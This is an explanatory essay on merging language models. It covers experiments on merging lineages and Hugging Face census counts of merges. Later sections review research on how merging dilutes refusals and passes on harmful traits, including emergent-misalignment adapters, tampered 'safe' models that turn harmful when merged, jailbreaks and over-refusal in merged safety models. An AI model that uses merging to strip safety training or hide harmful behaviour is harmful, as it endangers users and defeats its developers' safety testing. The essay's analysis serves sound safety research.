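Horoi and colleagues recommend choosing when to stop training separately for each task. In their tests on the language model T5, they stopped training each specialist when its accuracy on held-out data levelled off, after an average of 269 steps. TIES merges of these specialists scored 77.0 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for merges of specialists trained for 2,048 steps. They suggest that developers publish an intermediate version alongside the finished model, since the best version to use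 may not be the best one to merge.

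## Whether merging speeds the spread of traits

Copying and fine-tuning a popular model already spread its traits widely, so merging speeds that spread only if it combines skills from different branches sooner than further training would.

### Eight skills in sequence or in parallel

Suppose a model needs eight skills, and each takes one round of training of length T. A single lineage that learns them one after another takes 8T. Eight lineages can learn one skill each in a single round and then merge in pairs, which turns eight models into four, then two, then one. If a round of merging takes M, the total is T + 3M. For N skills, the two times are

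NT and T + M log₂N

M is usually short. Minut and colleagues merged models with seven billion weights on consumer graphics cards in under three minutes. Testing a merged model takes longer, about an hour and a half for 1,000 questions. If a round of training takes a day, the single lineage needs eight days, while the eight lineages need a day and about five hours.

The amount of training is the same either way, so the developer saves only waiting time. Anyone who holds all eight sets of training data could save about as much time by using eight times as many processors to train one model on the mixture, if the work divides perfectly. Merging has a clearer advantage when the data belong to different developers who will share weights but not data.

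The 8T total for the single lineage omits the training needed to preserve earlier learning. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) points out that later training, for example in programming or mathematics, can degrade what a model learned earlier. Developers counter this by mixing old examples into the new training data. If every round after the first includes one old example for every two new ones, the total rises from 8T to T + 7 × 1.5T, or 11.5T.

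Merging dilutes skills. Three rounds of equal averaging leave an eighth of each skill's weight change. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the trained answer survived two halvings but not a third, so eight skills of that kind would all disappear in the last round. Scaling the combined change back up helps, but the best merge of eight image specialists made that way still lost about 9 per cent of their accuracy.

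A developer can also retrain the merged model. If restoring each skill takes a fraction f of its original training, the total time becomes T + 3M + 8fT. With M close to zero, merging is faster than the single lineage if f is below 7/8. At f = 1/4, merging takes 3T and the single lineage takes 8T, so the speed-up falls from nearly eightfold to less than threefold. Merging then also needs more training overall, equivalent to ten rounds instead of eight.

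### Six generations of language models

Gilestro ran an experiment close to this idealised case. Three lineages started from the same frozen base, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. The skills came from public datasets and included answering science questions, finding answers in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each child started with its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones.

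The three lineages learned the same six skills in rotated orders. If one learned skills A to F in turn, another began with C and the third with E. No two lineages had a skill in common after two generations, but all three had learned all six skills after six generations.

Gilestro varied the rule for merging. When two adapters merged, he tried an equal mixture and a 30:70 mixture in each direction. He chose among them using 20 questions per skill and scored the result on 60 others. Under the optional rule, he kept the unmerged parent unless one of the three mixtures scored higher. The table gives the best lineage's final accuracy over all six skills, averaged over three repeats with different random seeds.

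| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Always merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage, reviewing old skills on self-generated examples | 0.31 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |
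| No population: one model learns all six skills alone | 0.80 |

Optional merging initially scored 0.68 against 0.60 for never merging, a difference of about 29 correct answers on a test of 360 questions. This lead was gone by the fifth generation. The two ended in a tie, with optional merging 0.03 behind in one repeat and 0.01 ahead in the other two.

For three generations, lineages that were forced to merge with another lineage did about as well as those that never merged, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The early advantage of optional merging therefore seems to have depended on being able to reject a bad merge. Forced merging also reduced accuracy on skills the lineages had already learned to 0.24, while it stayed near 0.78 in lineages that merged optionally or not at all.

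Merging with an ancestor did much less damage. The ancestor lacked the three newest skills, so averaging diluted them, but it had learned its other skills in the same way as its descendant. Even so, these lineages finished well below the ones that never merged.

### When the lineages refused to merge

Gilestro modelled the optional rule on a recombination modifier, a gene that controls how often other genes are shuffled between parents. In theory, such a gene should promote shuffling while partners have something useful to contribute and suppress it when they don't. He therefore expected lineages to refuse more merges as their partners ran out of new skills.

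Refusals rose from 44 per cent of proposed merges in the first generation to 100 per cent in the sixth. These shares fit nine decisions per generation, one for each of three lineages in three repeats, which would mean refusals rose from four to nine. But partners had less to offer with each generation, so this result couldn't separate the effect of the partner from the effect of time.

A second curriculum separated the effect of generation from the effect of what a partner could add. Every lineage began with the same skill, so partners had nothing new to offer at first. They had the most to offer in the third generation and nothing again at the end. Refusals rose from 44 to 89 per cent, whereas the prediction was that they would start high, fall and rise again. Over both curricula, with generation held constant, refusals had almost no correlation with what a partner could add (−0.07, with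 a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to 0.09).

The lineages that had to stop merging early, on a fixed timetable, scored 0.793, compared with 0.792 for the lineages that could refuse merges. The optional rule therefore succeeded because of when it stopped merging, and its choice of individual merges added nothing measurable. Its practical advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know the right stopping time beforehand.

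Gilestro also tested whether contradictory answering conventions determined when populations collapsed. Two of the six datasets had conflicting conventions, and he taught them either in the first two generations or in the last two. Populations with compulsory merging collapsed in both cases, to 0.28 and 0.39. When the conflicting datasets came last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before he had taught either of them. Conflict may make each merge more harmful, but it cannot explain when these populations failed.

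The adapters' age and the number of skills they held still rose together in all four curricula. The increase in refusals may also have a simpler cause. A merged child has less room to beat a parent as that parent approaches 0.80, which seems to be the most a single adapter can reach.

That would not explain the collapse, which the adapters' format may have caused. Each child continued training a rank-16 adapter. An adapter of that rank generally can't hold the exact average of two others of the same rank, so each merge may have added an error. The error could grow as the lineages' adapters move apart, and would probably be smaller when an adapter is merged with its own ancestor. Repeating the experiment with a higher rank would show whether this matters.

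### Adding selection

None of these lineages died out or left extra descendants. Selection is very important in the Fisher–Muller account because the first lineage to combine useful traits leaves more offspring. Gilestro therefore added a rule that replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after every generation. The copy took over the replaced lineage's place in the curriculum.

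Selection and merging both helped lineages improve sooner, but neither raised the level they finally reached. Even with selection, merging's early lead did not last. Lineages that never merged finished at 0.804, and those with the option to merge finished at 0.793, a gap of about four questions out of 360. The lineages with the option to merge finished behind in every repeat.

The evidence comes from a preprint by one author, which used one small base model and three repeats. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and did the analyses under his direction. The design also guaranteed that every lineage would get every skill, so merging could help a lineage get a skill sooner but was never the only way to get it. A sharper test would let each lineage train on only two of the six datasets. Lineages that never merged would then have no way to learn the other four skills,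 as happens when developers keep their data private.

### How common merges are

Merging is a minor form of reproduction in public repositories. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models in a 2025 census and found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation. They also found that adapters were far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants of their own, as were quantised models, which store weights with less precision to save memory.

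Even fine-tuned models seldom start long lineages. The census contains 191,072 links from a parent to its fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and grandchild. It contains almost 120 million pairs of siblings, because a few popular models have very large numbers of children. This is the pattern to expect if traits spread mainly by copying from a few sources.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives a newer count, from 3 February 2026, covering 685,139 models with usable records of descent.

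| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Quantised models | 124,908 |
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

Merges make up about 2 per cent of the network, and fine-tunes outnumber them 17 to 1. The categories add up to slightly more than the total, probably because some models belong to two.

Merges are much more prominent on leaderboards. Minut and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 30 per cent of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, were merges. A developer can make many merges in a day and submit only the best, which probably explains the difference. But a high rank doesn't guarantee many users or descendants. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 per cent of downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

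### One connected network?

Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merges become more popular, the repository may undergo a "phase transition" that joins nearly all its models into one network. Random network theory shows how this could happen suddenly. Each family can be represented as a point, and each merge between families as a line connecting two points. If the lines fall at random, the clusters stay small until there are half as many lines as points. Beyond that, one giant cluster forms and grows quickly as lines are added. With one and a half lines per point, it contains about 94 per cent of the points.

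By February 2026, the largest cluster held 299,490 models, or 44 per cent of the network, and the rest were spread across more than 29,000 smaller clusters. A cluster in which no model has two parents has one link fewer than it has models. The largest cluster has 24,531 links more than that, while all the others together have only 2,477 extra links. Models with several recorded parents are therefore heavily concentrated in the largest cluster, which is consistent with Laufer and colleagues' suggestion.

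But traits cannot travel along every link. The giant cluster includes the base models BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which differ so much in size and design that nobody could average their weights directly. The count of clusters also ignores the direction of descent. If models A and B are the parents of a merge, all three belong to one cluster, yet nothing passes from A to B. Only the merge and its descendants can have traits from both.

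Most ordinary merges shouldn't join separate families, because their parents need a common base. Some merges that seem to join two families may instead be evidence that the families' founders came from the same base and nobody recorded it.

### What a recorded link can prove

Records of descent depend largely on what developers choose to declare. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models have no documented parent. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

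Some declared links are misleading too. Aharon and colleagues checked a sample of 80 public adapters, and about two-thirds of those that loaded had a different base model from the one under test.

The weights can give better evidence of parentage. If a child model is a weighted average of two parents, each of its weights lies the same fraction of the way between the parents' matching weights. If one weight is 0.2 in parent A, 0.6 in parent B and 0.3 in the child, A's share is 75 per cent, and the other weights should give the same share. The modelDNA software samples weights from many models and finds the shares that best fit a merge. Its developers checked the method on merges with published recipes.

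Even proof that one model descends from another doesn't show that it inherited a particular trait. Later fine-tuning may have erased the trait, or one parent's share of a merge may have been too small for it to appear. Task labels are a poor substitute for testing the models. Laufer and colleagues found that the declared task changed on 23 per cent of links, but a model relabelled for a new purpose may keep its old ability. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) follows one ability, handling images together with text, along about three million recorded links, but it also relies on task labels, and it identifies families by their names.

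To show that a merge spread a trait, a researcher would have to remake the merge without one parent and check that the trait disappears. None of these censuses includes such a test.

### Mixing public models at random

Experiments on public fine-tunes give little reason to expect that useful traits would accumulate faster if developers merged public models much more often. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen base models. They merged random groups of 2 to 12 with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

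Only task arithmetic reliably produced models better than the base, and it improved average scores by less than 1 per cent in most cases. The gain grew with the number of parents, so the fine-tunes contained some complementary knowledge. The other methods, including newer ones designed to reduce interference, brought no notable improvement.

The result for TIES depends partly on its settings. Hitit and colleagues averaged the changes that survived trimming and the sign vote, then multiplied the average by 0.1. With 12 parents, their formula shrinks a change made by only one parent to 1/120 of its original size, which helps explain why the merged models performed much like the base. The benchmarks also measured general ability, so they could have missed a specialised skill that the merged models had inherited.

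Choosing parents could work better than drawing them at random. Liu and colleagues found that a few public adapters considerably improved the base model on particular tasks, while some tasks had no useful adapter. The limiting factor is then finding the right adapter, which sparse documentation makes harder.

### Merging inside laboratories

Public counts miss the merges developers make during their own training. Song and Zheng of Tencent describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models often train separate experts in different domains and then combine them into one model.

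The experts usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Training one model on every task at once is awkward because, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains, the developer must run all the task environments and scoring systems in parallel. With separate experts, each team can work at its own pace, much like the eight lineages in the calculation.

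*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes one such process, for a model that a company runs on its own machines. Its developers found that long reinforcement learning in a single domain made the model worse at general tasks, so they trained three copies of one fine-tuned model separately and merged them in two stages. They also tried training on two domains together, merging all three copies at once, and using the TIES merging method.

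Their merging method, SLERP, follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω]θ_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]θ_B

Here t sets the proportions and Ω is the angle between the parents' weights. This angle is usually small for fine-tunes of one base, so the arc is almost straight. With an angle of 2 degrees and t = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each parent's weights by 0.50008 instead of 0.5. It therefore does little to prevent dilution in closely related models.

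Dilution can be a particular problem after reinforcement learning, which tends to change few weights. One expert may therefore have changed a weight that the others did not. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* argues that merging methods designed for ordinary fine-tunes handle such scattered changes badly.

Instead of averaging weights, laboratories can also combine experts by distillation, in which a single student model learns each domain from the relevant expert as its teacher. According to *Replay, Don't Resample*, the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash used a version of this. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) counts distillation from several teachers as a kind of model merging, so a report that a laboratory "merged" its experts doesn't always mean that it averaged their weights.

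*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares three ways to combine skills from different domains in one model. Merging takes almost no compute once the experts exist. Training one model on a mixture of domains avoids training separate experts, but the result depends on getting the mixture right. With distillation, the student model learned fastest, but the method used the most compute overall, and the teachers' ability limited the student's.

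In these experiments, consolidation made the models more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. It did not measurably widen the range of problems they could solve, because the base model could already solve the same problems some of the time. The added reliability is useful, but it is a smaller gain than the term "union of skills" might suggest. Hitit and colleagues also cite work by the AI company Cohere and others in which merged models kept much of their experts' skill without exceeding it.

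An internal merge of expert models can have more influence than most public merges if the developer releases the result as a popular model, because everyone who builds on the release starts with the combined traits. The public record may show that release as a base model with no parents.

### Licences and access to weights

Licences probably restrict which public models people can combine. A merge may have to satisfy the licence conditions of every parent model, and these can clash, such as when one licence forbids commercial use and another requires derivatives to permit it. Models with no stated licence may also be left out. Liu and colleagues excluded such adapters from their experiment, as a cautious company would.

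Many developers seem to ignore licence conditions. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of child models declare a different licence from their parent's. Most of these changes are from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some appear to violate the original terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, but children that drop the licence most often adopt Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack Gemma's use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Licences may deter careful companies, but they do not seem to stop traits from spreading among hobbyists.

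Access to the weights is a much firmer limit. A company that keeps its weights private can merge its own experts as often as it likes, but outsiders cannot use those weights in merges. The company can also download open models and adapters, though moving their traits into its own family is difficult when the base models differ. Traits can leave a closed family when other developers train on text that its models have written, or through merging if the company releases the weights or someone leaks them.

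## How safety training and harmful behaviour pass into merged models

A developer who merges two models for their skills also mixes their safety training and their faults, often without testing for either. Models usually receive most of their safety training after pretraining, as a further change to the base model's weights, so merging can dilute it just as it dilutes a skill. Merging can also dilute harmful behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning, for the same reason.

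### Traits that need separate tests

Researchers measure several different traits under the heading of safety.

| Trait | What a test measures |
|---|---|
| Refusal | How many harmful requests the model declines |
| Toxic output | How often the model produces hateful or abusive text |
| Hazardous knowledge | How many questions about dangerous subjects it answers correctly |
| Broad misalignment | How often it gives harmful answers to harmless questions |
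| Triggered behaviour | What it does when the input contains a hidden signal |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. They trained one copy, the grader, to rate medical prompts from 0 to 3 for harmfulness, and the other, the refuser, to decline jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The grader rated 77 per cent of prompts correctly but refused only 0.8 per cent of jailbreaks, probably because it had learned to answer everything with a grade. The refuser refused 88 per cent of jailbreaks but rated only 0.8 per cent of prompts correctly.

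Broad misalignment is also separate from refusal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model that gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard jailbreak benchmark showed no strong sign of the change. A developer who ran only that benchmark could have judged the model safe.

Refusing more can also make a model worse. The refuser answered only 73.8 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 92.9 per cent for the original Gemma model. A safety score that only counted refusals would improve because of this drop.

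### One bad parent or two safe ones

The best-known study of merging and safety is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024). According to Choudhary and colleagues, it showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy applies to merging methods that use data to decide how much of each parent to include. According to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), they proposed generating synthetic data with safety as an explicit goal, so that the merged model has to do well on safety as well as on the parents' skills. This is artificial selection with a safety test added, and it can protect only the kinds of behaviour that the synthetic data cover.

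Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite the same study for the stronger claim that a merge can be highly misaligned even when every parent is safe. But they then describe its central conclusion as a single misaligned parent dominating the merge. Because that conclusion involves a misaligned parent, the study supports only the weaker claim about a bad parent.

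Ordinary safe parents seem to produce safe merges, at least on an easy test. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that all ten pairwise merges of five fine-tuned Llama 2 models gave, on average, almost no harmful responses to plainly worded harmful requests. The test did not include jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the merges resisted them as well as their parents did.

Models that refuse unsafe requests on their own can produce a harmful model when merged, if someone has tampered with them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) tested this with nine language models and four merging methods, and harmful response rates rose to as much as 85.4 per cent after merging. This is an engineered version of a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, in which genes that are harmless in their own lineages cause harm when combined in a hybrid. A developer who merges strangers' models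 therefore has to test the merged model, even if every parent has passed.

### A broad fault in a small file

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to behave badly in general. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with low-rank adapters, which they released for other researchers to study.

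Rao and colleagues repeated the smallest version, training a single rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, such an adapter holds 10,000 numbers, while the model has about 14 billion weights. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model rate every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as training began.

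A broad harmful trait can therefore fit in a very small file, and attaching that file to the right base model gives the model the trait. Public adapters are often poorly documented, so the person attaching one may not know what was in its training data. However, the adapter was attached to the same base model it was trained on, so the result does not show that the trait can move to another model family.

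Rao and colleagues also tested how long the trait lasts under further training. About 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to remove it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back, which suggested that the model had become resistant. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, more risky advice made the model misaligned again. So a descendant that seems to have lost a harmful trait may regain it easily, and the retraining data can make the repair look more stable than it is.

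They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had reported at the moment misalignment appears. They found sudden turns at some points in training, but these did not reliably match changes in behaviour. Checking an adapter's weights for sudden turns is therefore no substitute for questioning the model.

### Shared faults and diluted ones

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used Turner and colleagues' adapters to test what happens to this trait in a merge. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and both caused broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged the two with each other, and merged misaligned adapters with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. They scaled the benign adapter's changes to the same size as the misaligned adapter's, so that neither had an advantage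 from size alone.

The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained after merging. When both parents were misaligned, 100 per cent would mean that the merged model was as misaligned as the weighted average of its parents.

| Base model and partner | Partner's share 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89 | 84 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 |
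| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Only about 1 per cent of the trait remained after an equal merge with a benign model, whereas Jenkin's blending would have left half. The merge halves the weight change but reduces the behaviour by much more, as in the earlier yes-or-no example.

This can happen even when the benign partner contains no safety training. Zhou and Rodolà found the same pattern when they replaced the partner with random numbers, and when they shrank the misaligned adapter without adding a partner.

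When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept the trait, even though the parents had learned it from different subject matter. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) had found that emergent misalignment lies largely along a common direction in a model's internal features. That would explain the result, since averaging preserves a change that both parents share.

Merging removed less of the specific harmful behaviour a model had been trained on than of its broader misalignment. When the benign partner had a share of 0.4, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10 per cent of its broad misalignment but 37 per cent of its tendency to give harmful answers to medical questions. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, with four adapters and seven shares. The specific behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad misalignment did so in none. A developer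 who tests a merged model only with general questions may therefore find nothing wrong, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy, meaning that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour in more than one place. Their evidence is that the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment when they deleted random parts of each adapter. But deleting half of an adapter's changes at random also halves its expected effect, unless the remaining changes are scaled up, as in DARE. The results look like ordinary dilution, since deleting half of the changes left 1 per cent of the broad misalignment, the same as an equal merge did.

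A simpler explanation is that, at full strength, the model prefers bad answers by a larger margin on the narrow subject than on others. Suppose the base model prefers a good answer by 2 points, and the adapter adds 6 points to the bad answer on medical questions but only 3 on other subjects. At full strength, the model gives bad answers on every subject. At 60 per cent strength, the adapter adds 3.6 points on medical questions and 1.8 on others, so the model gives bad answers only on medical questions. Zhou and Rodolà did not test this explanation against theirs.

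The merging method affected how much harmful behaviour survived. With a benign partner at a share of 0.25 on Qwen, DARE kept 50 per cent of the broad misalignment, plain addition 36 per cent and TIES 19 per cent. These figures are rough, since plain addition had kept 51 per cent in the main experiment, but TIES kept less than the other two methods at nearly every share on both base models. This is surprising because its designers meant it to protect changes that only one parent has made. TIES is still not a reliable safety filter, because it left 44 per cent of the harmful medical behaviour.

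A partner's effect depends on its strength as well as its nominal share. When Zhou and Rodolà stopped matching the sizes of the changes, an adapter trained for information retrieval removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment at a share of only 0.1, while a mathematics adapter at the same share did not.

### Merging back towards the base model

Safety training can fade in the same way when a developer merges a finished model with its own base. Developers have a good reason to try this, because post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and behave safely, also makes it overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that mixing in some of the base model's weights made a model's confidence match its accuracy better, and often improved the accuracy too.

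They tested the safety of these merges with two benchmarks. ToxiGen covers hateful statements, and a higher score means a safer model. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so lower is safer. The table also gives Gemma's scores for following instructions. All scores are percentages.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Gemma-3-12B, instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
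|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (no merging) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Adding 10 per cent of the base model removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's. The same Gemma merge kept 98 per cent of the gain in following instructions, so a developer who tested only that ability would have seen almost no change.

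WMDP scores hardly moved because post-training had barely changed them in the first place. Gemma's score was nearly the same before and after post-training, and Qwen's fell by only 2.4 points. Post-training had changed how the models behaved but left most of their hazardous knowledge in place. A model can refuse a dangerous question that it has the knowledge to answer, and that knowledge remains available if merging weakens the refusals.

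But the study does not measure refusal directly, so it can't show how large the base model's share must be before refusals fail. ToxiGen may also not measure what the model writes. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier describe it as a test of generated toxicity, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, where the standard version of ToxiGen has the model judge whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's score stayed between 43.2 and 43.3 from the base model up to a share of 0.5, as one would expect if it gave nearly every statement the same answer. If so, the jump between 0.9 and 1 may partly reflect the model starting to answer such questions properly.

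They argue that the base model sets a "Safety Floor", because it is already public and no merge is less safe. Their figures don't quite support the second claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and most scored higher on hazardous knowledge, though the differences are small and are reported without margins of error. A more serious problem is that the base model follows instructions badly. A merge with the same knowledge that follows instructions much better could be more useful to someone with harmful aims, even with the same two safety scores.

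Selecting the share by one test can also remove a safety trait that the test does not measure. On a difficult test of general knowledge, the Gemma merge did best at a share of 0.4, scoring 44.3 per cent against 39.8 per cent for the unmerged instruction-tuned model. At that share, its ToxiGen score was no better than the base model's, so anyone who chose the merge by accuracy would lose the whole measured gain in toxicity safety. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier warn developers to run thorough safety tests before using such a merge.

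Merging a model with an earlier, safer version of itself can also restore safety. Developers often find that fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a particular job makes it less safe. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averaging the weights from before and after this fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and also improved performance on the job. This method needed no extra safety data, which is useful because the original safety training data are seldom public.

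### When refusal crowds out judgement

Two protective traits can also compete. Choudhary and colleagues merged their grader and their refuser in equal shares. The table gives selected results in per cent. For the last two rows, they trained the refuser on 9,000 examples, the same number as the grader, instead of about 262,000.

| Model | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
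|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE then TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| Plain average, less refusal data | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| DARE then TIES, less refusal data | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

Refusal survived every merge of the full-data models, while grading nearly disappeared. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes. With almost 30 times as much training data, the refuser had changes four to five times larger than the grader's in every layer, so an average of the two reflects the refuser much more. TIES adds to the imbalance because its trimming and sign election both favour larger changes. When the two models' changes had opposite signs, the election chose the refuser's sign 73.5 per cent of the time.

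Matching the amount of training data gave this explanation only partial support. When refusal was trained on less data, it became weaker in every merge, and with DARE then TIES it fell almost to the level of the original Gemma model. But grading did not recover under plain averaging or TIES, and reached only 20 per cent with DARE. The imbalance in size helps to determine which trait survives, but removing much of it did not let the merge keep both.

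Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the two specialists don't pull in opposite directions, because their task vectors are almost perpendicular. But their behaviour can still conflict. On a dangerous medical question, one parent would answer with a number and the other would refuse, and no single reply can do both. Gilestro found that the angle between two weight changes was a poor guide to this kind of conflict.

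The grading scores also suggest conflict. Guessing among four grades should give about 25 per cent, so a merge that scores 12.7 or 0.6 must often be giving no valid grade. It may still be able to judge how harmful a prompt is but refuse to reply with a number. Conflict is only an inference here, since Choudhary and colleagues did not test for it. They could compare the probabilities that the merged model gives to the four grades before it replies. If the grades it favours still rise with the harmfulness of the prompt, the model can still judge harm even though it often fails to give a grade.

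### Adding and protecting safety

Developers can use task vectors to make models safer. Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic text by fine-tuning a language model on toxic comments, then subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. Song and Zheng note that subtracting a large amount often makes the model less fluent and worse at other tasks, while subtracting a small amount may leave too much of the unwanted behaviour. They also point out that subtracting a safety vector can make a safety-trained model unsafe again.

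RESTA (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety vector to a fine-tuned model that has become less safe. A related method, MergeAlign, combines a specialist model's task vector with one from a general model that has had safety training. The specialist gains safety without its own safety training, much as a bacterium gains resistance from a neighbour's plasmid. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports that MergeAlign was tested only on models with 7 or 8 billion weights and in a few domains.

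Adding an alignment vector can have more effect than the training behind it would suggest. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* describes ExPO, a method that takes the change from a small amount of training on human preferences and adds it to a model without such training. With 10 or 20 per cent of the preference data, ExPO gave results comparable to using all of it. These results are from AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how well a model responds to instructions, so they do not show that refusals improve as much.

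Adding safety changes to every layer can weaken the skill that the developer wanted to keep. SafeMERGE therefore compares the changes in each layer of a fine-tuned model with those in a safety-trained one, and merges only the layers where the two sets of changes point in sufficiently different directions. Roy and colleagues report that it consistently reduced harmful outputs from versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, with negligible loss of usefulness. LED-Merging, by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. It estimates which neurons matter most to each parent model and keeps the conflicting changes apart.

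Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, starts from a safety-trained model and looks for a combined change δ that minimises

L = L_geo + λ_align L_align + λ_bud L_bud

L_geo keeps the merge close to the specialists. L_align penalises movement in the directions to which safe behaviour is most sensitive, and L_bud adds a penalty if an alignment score falls below a chosen minimum. The two λ coefficients weight these penalties. In a simple example with two directions, Roy and colleagues set the penalty for a change at 9δ₁² + δ₂². A one-unit move in the sensitive direction is therefore penalised nine times as much as a one-unit move in the other, so the merge mostly changes the model in the direction that does less harm to safety.

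AlignMerge reports better alignment scores than TIES, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign across five model families, while matching or beating the best specialist on reasoning and following instructions. But one of those scores, which measures how cleanly a model's internal features separate safe from unsafe text, is also one on which AlignMerge requires merged models to reach a minimum, and a method should do well on a measure that it optimises. Choudhary and colleagues' experiment shows why such internal measures need checking against behaviour. Their merges still relied on about half or more of the attention heads that the grader had needed, yet none graded more than 12.9 per cent of prompts correctly.

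Toxicity and alignment ratings don't show whether a model has become too cautious. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look dangerous. The same conflict appears in Choudhary and colleagues' table, where the merges that refused the most jailbreaks also answered the fewest harmless prompts.

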